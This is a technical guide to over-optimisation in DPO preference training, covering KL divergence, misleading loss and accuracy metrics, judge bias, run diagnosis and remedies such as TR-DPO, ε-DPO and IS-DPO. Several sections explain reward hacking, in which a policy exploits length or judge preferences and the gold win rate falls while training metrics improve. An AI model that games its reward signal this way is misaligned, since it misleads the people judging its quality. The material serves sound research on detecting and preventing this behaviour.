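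The position of the peak depends on the set-up. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several offline losses on a summarisation task and found that all of them performed best at the same KL, but at different values of $\beta$. So within one task, KL can be a better guide to the peak than $\beta$. Response quality at that KL can still vary. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) report that adjusting $\beta$ separately for each pair gives a more efficient trade-off between KL and performance than periodically updating the reference model.

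More preference data should move the peak to the right. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from a simple model in which the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average, and choosing it costs about $\log n$ nats of KL. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can be at most

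$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this model, KL beyond $\log(1 + 2pM)$ can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data extends the useful range by only about 2.3 nats.

An experiment tested the predicted effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

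The formula does not give a usable KL limit for a DPO run. With $p = 1$ and 92,000 comparisons, the useful range would end at 12 nats, but Nguyen and colleagues report that IS-DPO settled at about 30 nats without over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Trained policies need much more KL for the same improvement, as Gao's comparison of PPO with best-of-$n$ showed.

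### Loss, accuracy and likelihood as guides to quality

The numbers that a DPO trainer already logs are poor substitutes for judging the quality of the model's responses. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against preference accuracy, which Hugging Face's trainer logs as `rewards/accuracies`. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Loss was no better at predicting win rate, although in pretraining and SFT a lower loss usually goes with a better model. Both accuracy and loss are calculated on responses in the dataset, so they can keep improving while probability moves to worse responses outside it.

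*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) examined the likelihood of chosen responses in larger models, Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, then used a closed reward model to compare their outputs with those of other companies' models on 433 prompts. Neither a higher likelihood of chosen responses nor a larger gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses reliably improved the results. Under DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with falling performance after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints often had mid-range likelihoods for both chosen and rejected responses.

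Shi and colleagues did not measure KL, so their curves don't directly replicate Rafailov's. But the curves show that the basic problem is not confined to very small models.

They also found that models that assigned a higher likelihood to chosen responses scored better on two tests of factual recall, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The best checkpoint for open-ended requests may therefore not be the best one for factual questions, and a single quality score can hide this tradeoff.

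### Entropy and top-token probability

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that use the policy's next-token probabilities and need no judge. One is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates.

A two-token example shows why the direction of change matters. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response's token a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1. As training lowers the first probability and raises the second, the entropy changes as follows.

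| Chosen token | Alternative | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Entropy rises at first because the policy assigns more probability to alternatives. In Shi's DPO and IPO runs, performance often improved during this phase. Entropy later falls because the alternatives have become more probable than the chosen tokens. The turning points in entropy and performance often coincided. The entropy value alone would not be enough to tell the two phases apart, since it is the same in the first and last rows.

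The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. Shi and colleagues saw this under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while performance declined. If the top ten tokens hold 99 per cent of the probability at each step, a 300-token response sampled at temperature 1 will contain about three tokens from outside that group, compared with about 15 if they hold 95 per cent. Some of those tokens may be harmless, but others can send the text in a strange direction or into another language.

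Both signs take little compute and look useful for deciding when to run a proper evaluation, but they don't measure quality. Entropy can also fall because the policy has become rightly confident about an answer, and some requests, such as for a random number, need a broad distribution. Shi's evidence comes from one model family, with a single reward model as the judge, and the best threshold for stopping would probably differ between datasets.

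### Length as an exploited feature

Length is the best-known example of a feature that DPO can exploit. If judges chose the longer response somewhat more often, the policy can lower its loss by learning to favour longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO responses kept getting longer during training after their true win rate stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a length correction in the loss would solve the problem for the 2.8B model. The correction changed the relation between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length was not the only feature that the policy exploited. The corrected model won more often when the evaluation accounted for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL. They suggest that the correction might even make over-optimisation worse.

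They also measured how well a sampled response's length predicted its log-ratio. The relation was strongest for the 1B model and for runs with a small KL, so they suggested that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. This is plausible, but the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log-ratio by about the same amount, longer responses will have larger log-ratios even without any preference for length. Comparing the average length of responses from the policy and the reference model on the same prompts is a more direct check for a length preference.

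Response length is an unreliable sign of exploitation, which can occur without longer responses and is not their only possible cause. In Shi's experiments, output length in tokens did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of the chosen responses at either model size. To separate length from quality, one can compare responses of similar length or use a judge's score that corrects for length.

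### Reward hacking at a small KL

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that a policy close to the reference model is not necessarily safe, though the hump may suggest that it is. Their argument concerns partial coverage, where the dataset has many comparisons for some responses and very few for others. A rare response may win or lose its only comparison by luck. If its true reward is 1 below its opponent's, it still has a 27 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

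The resulting errors are called Type I and Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by chance and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response loses by chance and the policy stops producing it, even if the reference model already produced it often.

Their proofs use problems with three possible responses and policies that can make one response at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as another. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Two policies at the edge of that range are:

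| | Policy that favours A | Policy that favours C |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| Expected reward (reference: 0.50) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both policies have the same small KL, so a KL penalty would be the same for both, even though one has improved and the other has got worse.

Rashidinejad and Tian show that, for some problems of this kind, Type I hacking leaves DPO's expected reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, with a probability of at least 10 per cent. This holds for any $\beta$. For Type II, they construct a case where the starting policy is already the best available and DPO lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10 per cent. Adding an SFT term to DPO does not prevent this failure.

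These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often a real run fails this way. A language model also generalises between similar responses, so other comparisons may offset the effect of one unlucky label. Still, the proofs are a good reason to measure quality even when the KL is low. Type II hacking may show up only in a comparison with the reference model's samples.

### The slope of quality against KL

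The change in independently judged quality as KL increases distinguishes improvement from exploitation. The KL value alone cannot, because a policy at 0.12 nats may already be worse than the reference model, and one at 30 nats may be better than at any earlier point in training.

As long as quality rises with KL, the additional divergence is worth having. If quality falls while the margin or another training signal keeps improving, the run is over-optimising. If quality stays flat as KL grows, the policy may be exploiting the training signal, or it may be changing in ways that affect neither the signal nor the quality. Reading the new responses can help distinguish the two.

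Suppose three checkpoints have KLs of 8, 14 and 22 nats and win rates of 58, 63 and 57 per cent against the same fixed set of responses. The measured win rate falls by 6 points between the last two checkpoints. With 256 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points if the two measurements are independent, so the decline could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts it would be about 2.2 points, and the decline would be fairly convincing. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of the noise from differences between prompts. Comparing the last two checkpoints directly also helps.

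The slope should come from checkpoints of one run, or from runs that differ only in $\beta$. A line between a DPO policy and a PPO policy may mostly reflect the difference in how efficiently the two methods use KL. The sampling settings should also stay the same, because changing the temperature can change both the KL estimate and the win rate.

### The limits of model judges

In the experiments of Gao and Nguyen, the gold reward model defines true quality, so it can't be wrong. In a real run, the judge is another imperfect model. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained several versions of DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, then had both a reward model and GPT-4 compare the outputs with the dataset's chosen responses. They also trained versions on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge for both.

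| Method | Reward model, dialogue (% won) | GPT-4, dialogue (% won) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% won) | MT-Bench (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |

On the dialogue data, the reward model ranked the length-corrected version first and GPT-4 ranked it last by a wide margin. The results don't show whether GPT-4 favoured longer answers or the reward model missed a real loss of quality. Even when GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, χPO came first of the three on AlpacaEval and last on MT-Bench. A slope measured with one judge on one set of prompts may therefore reverse with a different judge or different prompts.

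The judge's independence from the training labels also matters. If the same model labels the preference pairs and later judges the policy, a policy that learns to exploit that model's biases will appear to improve. This does not explain the hump, because Nguyen's gold model both labelled the summaries and judged the results, and the win rate still fell. Scores from the judge that supplied the labels can therefore reveal over-optimisation, but a rise in those scores is weak evidence of improvement.

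Judges may also favour whichever response comes first, so Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order. This spreads the bias evenly between the two models, but doesn't correct for a preference for length, confidence or a familiar style. A sample of human ratings, or at least a second judge from a different model family, can help reveal those preferences.

The choice of opponent affects the slope too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gain of 0.5 raises a win rate of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but one of 92 per cent only to 95 per cent. Against a weak opponent, the curve may therefore look flat while the policy is still improving, and an equal decline will be just as hard to see. A stronger opponent, or an earlier checkpoint of the same run, keeps the win rate closer to 50 per cent, where changes in quality are easiest to detect.

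## Diagnosing a run and choosing a response

Diagnosis starts before the first update, when every log-ratio should be zero if the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. An error here carries over into later readings and is much harder to find once training has also changed the log-ratios.

### Log-ratios at step 0

A few dozen pairs are enough for this check. The largest absolute log-ratio is a better test than the mean, which can be close to zero when individual values are not. The pairs should be scored before training, since the first line of a training log may already average over several updates. An accuracy of 0 is expected here, because every pair is an exact tie and ties don't count as correct.

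| What the log-ratios look like at step 0 | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| They change when the code scores the same batch again | Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training | Turn dropout off and score the batch twice |
| Small, stable and of either sign | The two models run at different numerical precision | Load both at the same precision |
| Large on some or all pairs, with no clear pattern | The two models received different text | Compare the token numbers that each model scored |
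| Large, and mostly positive on text like the SFT data | The reference is a checkpoint from before SFT | Load the SFT checkpoint as the reference explicitly |

It is easy to use the wrong reference checkpoint with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a set-up in which the user supplies no reference model and the trainer gets one by removing the adapter. This works if the user has first merged the SFT adapter into the model and added a new adapter for DPO. If DPO continues training the SFT adapter instead, the reference is the model from before SFT.

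Hugging Face also shows how to load the reference model in 8-bit form to save memory. If the resulting rounding error averages 0.001 nats per token, it adds up to half a nat over 500 tokens. That hardly matters for a log-ratio of −90, but it would be much larger than the KL of a policy that has just begun to diverge from the reference model.

The step-0 check finds only some faults in the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The log-ratios will not be zero if the reference log-probabilities were precomputed with a different template or length limit, but they will still be zero if both models receive the same wrong template. The simplest way to find that error is to convert one training example back into text and read it.

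### Measurements during the run

The first step in interpreting the plotted number is to check where the responses came from, whether the code summed or averaged the log-ratio over tokens, whether it multiplied the log-ratio by β, and which model's log-probability it subtracted.

The next step is to measure reverse KL separately. One way is to generate one response to each of a few hundred held-out prompts by plain sampling from the current weights, then average the log-ratios. At a true KL of 9 nats, 256 prompts give a standard error of about $\sqrt{18/256} = 0.27$ nats, or somewhat more if the KL differs a lot between prompts. A complete entry would be "9.0 ± 0.3 nats per response, 0.030 nats per token, mean length 300 tokens". The first figure is the KL in the objective. The second helps to show whether a rise comes only from longer responses. The number of responses that reach the maximum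 length is also worth recording.

The mean log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses belong next to this, preferably computed on held-out pairs. They measure how the probability of existing text has changed, which the sampled KL does not.

Quality needs to be measured at several checkpoints, using the same prompts each time and controlling for length. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with DPO at β = 0.01, its average output length grew from 205 to 359. A judge biased towards long answers would have counted some of that growth as higher quality. The paper therefore uses the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how much length influenced the judge and removes that influence from the score.

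The last step is to read some of the responses. Hugging Face points out that faults such as a bug in the prompt, or settings that cut responses off too soon, are very obvious in the text but very hard to see in the metrics.

### Five hypothetical runs

All five runs use β = 0.1, and the number after ± is one standard error. Three of the runs include log-ratios for the dataset's responses, which a DPO trainer would log as follows.

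| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | `rewards/chosen` | `rewards/rejected` | Margin | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −30 | −1.2 | −3.0 | 1.8 | 0.153 |
| −90 | −160 | −9.0 | −16.0 | 7.0 | 0.0009 |
| +150 | −350 | +15.0 | −35.0 | 50.0 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |

If the log-ratio is −12 for chosen responses and −30 for rejected ones, sampled KL is 9 ± 1 nats, and the win rate is rising, the policy has clearly moved away from the reference model, and so far the judge prefers its responses. The negative chosen log-ratio is ordinary after SFT on similar responses. These numbers don't show where the lost probability went, or whether raising KL by a few more nats will also improve the responses. The run should continue to another checkpoint. Meanwhile, comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's on the same prompts may reveal kinds of answer the policy has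 stopped giving. If factual accuracy or refusals matter, they need separate tests.

One run has a chosen log-ratio of −90, a rejected log-ratio of −160 and a sampled KL of 60 nats, while its win rate is falling and its responses are getting longer. If the fall in win rate is larger than the noise, this run is over-optimising, which can't be detected from the loss because it is almost zero. It is unclear whether length is the cause. Longer responses raise the total KL even when the KL per token stays the same. For example, 60 nats over 400 tokens and 30 nats over 200 tokens are both 0.15 nats per token. The next check is a length-controlled comparison with earlier checkpoints. If the judge tends to favour long answers, the real decline is probably worse than the raw win rate suggests.

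The end token is also worth checking in this run. Of the tokens that Liu and colleagues examined, DPO lowered its probability the most, and the drop was larger at lower values of β. An average log-ratio of −10 means a token is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, so a policy with that change in its end token may hardly ever stop on its own.

**A sampled KL of −0.1 ± 0.3** is a third of a standard error below zero, which is no evidence of a fault. On its own, it is compatible with a true KL of up to about half a nat. It does not show that the policy is unchanged or that its responses are as good as the reference model's.

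The next check is how many responses went into the average. With ten, a standard error of 0.3 means the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.95. The KL should be roughly half the square of that, or 0.45, so the result is unremarkable and needs more data. If the true KL is 0.3, 400 responses would reduce the standard error to about 0.04. With 64 responses, however, the same standard error of 0.3 means a standard deviation of 2.4 and a predicted KL of 2.9 nats. That is ten standard errors above the measured average, so a sampling fault is likely even though the average looks harmless.

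**A sampled KL of −3 ± 0.4** is 7.5 standard errors below zero, so something is wrong with the measurement. The value can't be used to estimate how far the policy has moved, and reporting +3 instead would be a guess.

Scoring plain samples from the reference model with the same code tests the sign. Their average log-ratio has to be zero or below, so a clearly positive result means the code subtracts the wrong way round. If the sign is right, the next step is to generate new responses from the current weights with plain sampling and include the end token in the score. If the average is still far below zero, the next check is to compare the log-probabilities from the generation software with those from the training code. Offline DPO doesn't train on this estimate, so the run can continue during these checks, but nobody should choose a new β based on the estimate.

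In the *DPO* forum thread, the log-ratios at the default β were +150 for chosen responses and −350 for rejected ones. These values do not determine the sampled KL or the quality of the policy's own responses.

The next step is to check the same two numbers on held-out data, which would show how much of the change is specific to the training examples. If the chosen responses are also near +150 there, a comparison with plain SFT on the chosen responses would show how much of the improvement required preference training. Even with an average margin of 50, the policy may still rank a minority of pairs the wrong way round, and `rewards/accuracies` would show whether it does. After that, this run needs a sampled KL and a quality comparison that includes some early checkpoints.

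### An earlier checkpoint or a different β

For the run at 60 nats, going back to an earlier checkpoint takes the least work because it requires no new training. It also fits the finding that quality often peaks before DPO has used half of the data. However, the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest will on average be about 3.5 points above the true win rate. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

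A new run with a different β changes how large a log-ratio difference DPO needs for a given loss. Older documentation from Hugging Face gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Liu and colleagues tried lower values on two 7-billion-parameter models and obtained these length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
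| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Both models scored best with β below the usual range. But β = 0.01 gave Mistral its best score and made Tülu worse than it was before DPO, although the models are the same size and were trained on the same preference data. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, but the two drops at the bottom of the table are stronger evidence.

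Ranking accuracy would have been misleading here. When β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.005, the share of validation pairs in which the Mistral policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 60.5 to 70.4 per cent, but its benchmark score dropped by almost four points. Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by validation loss, which is a doubtful guide to quality, so the best checkpoint at each β might give somewhat different results.

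The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger Mistral model as the reference for Mistral 7B, the best β rose to 1.0 and the score rose to 20.25. The stronger model itself scored 20.55, so the policy may mainly have learned to imitate it. With the same reference model, Tülu never got back to its starting score. Runs like these also fail the step-0 check by design, because the policy and the reference differ from the start.

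After the run at 60 nats, the natural choice for a new run is a higher β. For the run at 9 nats with a rising win rate, a lower β is worth trying if quality levels off while the KL is still small. SquaredPO, like a higher β, mostly keeps the policy close to the reference.

### Moving the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposes TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. After every step, a soft update sets the reference parameters to $\alpha$ times the policy's parameters plus $1 - \alpha$ times the old reference parameters. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every $\tau$ steps.

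Their reasoning is based on the curvature of the DPO loss with respect to the margin $m$. This curvature is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.0009 at a margin of 7. They suspect that once the probabilities of the dataset's responses begin to fall, such a flat loss makes the fall hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

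TR-DPO's results are good but uneven. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B after SFT scored 18.2 with DPO, 27.3 with TR-DPO's soft updates and 27.7 with its hard updates. For the soft updates, Gorbatovski and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.8$, the best of the eight values they tried on the same benchmark, while $\alpha = 0.1$ and $0.2$ did slightly worse than DPO. In direct comparisons between Pythia models of three sizes, on dialogue and summarisation, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 cases.

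Some of those comparisons are weak tests of hard updates. The summarisation data had 73,396 pairs, so one epoch in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. With $\tau = 512$, the run replaced its reference model once, with about 60 steps left. The runs with $\tau = 32$, which replaced it about 14 times, are a much better test.

TR-DPO also changes what the log measures. After each hard update, the log-ratios return to zero, and any KL computed from the current reference covers only the training since that update. Adding up the KLs from each stretch does not give the KL from the original model. Suppose a policy's probability of answering A moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the reference is reset, and the probability then moves to 0.9. The two stretches have KLs of 0.082 and 0.116 nats, which add up to 0.198, but the KL from the original model is 0.368.

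Soft updates make the logged metrics even less informative. If the policy moves by the same amount at every step, the reference trails it by $(1 - \alpha)/\alpha$ of a step, or two-thirds of a step at $\alpha = 0.6$. The logged rewards then stay close to zero and the loss close to 0.693, however far the policy has moved from the original model. Anyone who uses TR-DPO should therefore measure the KL from a frozen copy of that model.

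By that measure, TR-DPO usually moves further than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the extra distance is harmless because GPT-4 scored TR-DPO's responses higher than DPO's at the same KL from the original model. At equal KL, TR-DPO also kept more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which suggests that less had shifted to unseen text. The quality scores came from only 150 provocative prompts.

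Lee and colleagues compared TR-DPO with their own method, ε-DPO, using a different model and judge. They also found that TR-DPO moved further than DPO. Their finding that ε-DPO uses KL better than TR-DPO does not contradict Gorbatovski's result, because TR-DPO could still use KL better than DPO.

TR-DPO adds about 3 to 4 per cent to DPO's training time. Training became unstable at $\alpha = 0.9$ and at values of $\tau$ below 16, and Hugging Face warns that its version does not work with LoRA-style adapters or precomputed reference log-probabilities. TR-DPO is also a poor way to fix a run that has already gone wrong, because switching it on at 60 nats would make the degraded policy the new reference, and training would start pushing the policy away from that reference again.

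### Adjusting each pair

ε-DPO keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts β for each pair. To decide on the adjustment, it estimates how the policy would rank the pair if β were slightly lower or higher. Running new training for each value would be far too expensive, so Lee and colleagues approximate the two policies by combining logits that DPO has already computed:

$$\text{lower } \beta: \; (1 + \varepsilon) f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{higher } \beta: \; (1 - \varepsilon) f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

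Here $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference model. The method then compares the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the lower, current and higher β. If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets $\beta/(1 + \varepsilon)$. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets $\beta/(1 - \varepsilon)$. Otherwise β stays the same. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two alternatives are 0.099 and 0.101. The batch average becomes β for the next step, so small adjustments can accumulate over a run.

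The table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard is another benchmark in which a model judges responses to difficult requests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

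Hard updates gained 9.3 points over DPO on raw win rate but only 2.5 with length controlled, and nothing on Arena-Hard. Choosing by raw win rate alone would have meant picking the wrong method. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so small differences in set-up may explain part of ε-DPO's lead. Because β changes during an ε-DPO run, dividing `rewards/chosen` by the starting β no longer gives the log-ratio, so it's better to log the log-ratio directly.

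Importance sampling adjusts the weight of each pair and leaves β alone. In IS-DPO, Nguyen and colleagues multiply a pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and cap the result so that no pair dominates. Without the cap, and if the pairs came from the reference model, the weighted loss would equal on average the loss on pairs from the current policy. The weight falls very quickly. Log-ratios of −1 and −2 give a weight of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, and those of −12 and −30 give about $6 \times 10^{-19}$.

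Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, which seems right. Pairs drop out of training as the policy moves away from them, so the method can halt a fall in their probability but can do little to reverse it. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, IS-DPO's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO. The gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench were small. IS-DPO is most attractive when judging many checkpoints is impractical, since it doesn't need an evaluation set to decide when to stop.

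### An SFT term or fresh pairs

An SFT term pushes up the absolute probability of the chosen responses, which DPO's margin ignores. It makes sense when those responses are good and the policy is shifting probability from them to worse ones. It does not use the policy's own samples. In Nguyen's comparison on the dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO with an SFT term won 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for plain DPO. On summaries, it still over-optimised at β = 0.01. If very similar pairs are causing the drop in probability, filtering them out by CHES score is a more direct remedy.

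If the loss includes an SFT term, a rising `rewards/chosen` is weak evidence of success, because the term raises it directly. An SFT term would also be an odd choice for the run at +150 nats, where the chosen responses have already gained plenty of probability.

Fresh pairs from the current policy are the only option here that collects new information about the text that probability moved to. In the earlier three-response example, the far policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.92. If it generates two responses per prompt, they differ about 15 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the differing pairs include C, which the original data did not cover. If C is bad, DPO on the new pairs would lower its probability.

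The earlier comparison of online and offline training supports this, but online training did not remove the peak, so the checks are still necessary. Online training also takes much more work, because someone has to generate the responses and a judge has to label them. One round of new pairs from the best checkpoint is a compromise that takes less work, though the pairs become outdated as further training changes the policy. The final evaluation should use a different judge from the one that labelled the pairs.

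If a run has passed its peak, it is sensible to return to an earlier checkpoint first, then start a new run at a higher β. If reading the generations shows that probability has moved to bad responses that the data never covered, collecting new preference pairs addresses the cause and is worth the expense.

### Fixed KL thresholds

The best-known fixed limit comes from Hugging Face's FAQ, which recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10. The recommendation is for reinforcement learning with a reward model, not for DPO, and the FAQ cites no experiment to support it. The range makes sense as a rough guide for short outputs, and the FAQ's example settings stop every response at 32 tokens.

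A KL limit of 10 nats per response allows an average of 0.31 nats per token over 32 tokens but only 0.02 over 500, so it is about 16 times stricter per token for the longer response. A per-token limit doesn't solve this, because the changes that matter may be concentrated in a few tokens, such as those that determine whether the model refuses. In a longer response, those changes raise the average less but matter just as much.

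The limit can also be far too generous. If the reference model gives a particular response one time in a thousand and the policy always gives it, the KL is $\log 1000 = 6.9$ nats. A policy that answered an unsafe request with the same harmful text every time could therefore stay within the limit. On a question with two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, even a policy that always picks the wrong one would stay well below the limit.

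IS-DPO levelled off at about 30 nats, three times the recommended maximum. The IS-DPO paper gives the formula for its KL estimate with the probability ratio upside down. At a log-ratio of 30 nats, the printed formula would return about $10^{13}$, so the code presumably used the correct one. For their win rates, Nguyen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-$p$ of 0.95, and Gorbatovski and colleagues generated Pythia's responses with a top-$k$ of 40 and a top-$p$ of 0.7. If either group measured KL on those responses, its numbers are not comparable with a KL from plain sampling.

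Only the lower end of the range, zero, carries over to every model, task and length.

A team that repeatedly trains similar models can find its own upper limit for KL. If quality peaked at around 20 nats in two or three earlier runs with the same starting model, prompts and maximum length, 15 nats is a reasonable point to start judging every checkpoint. The team would need to recheck the limit after changing any of these or the preference data.
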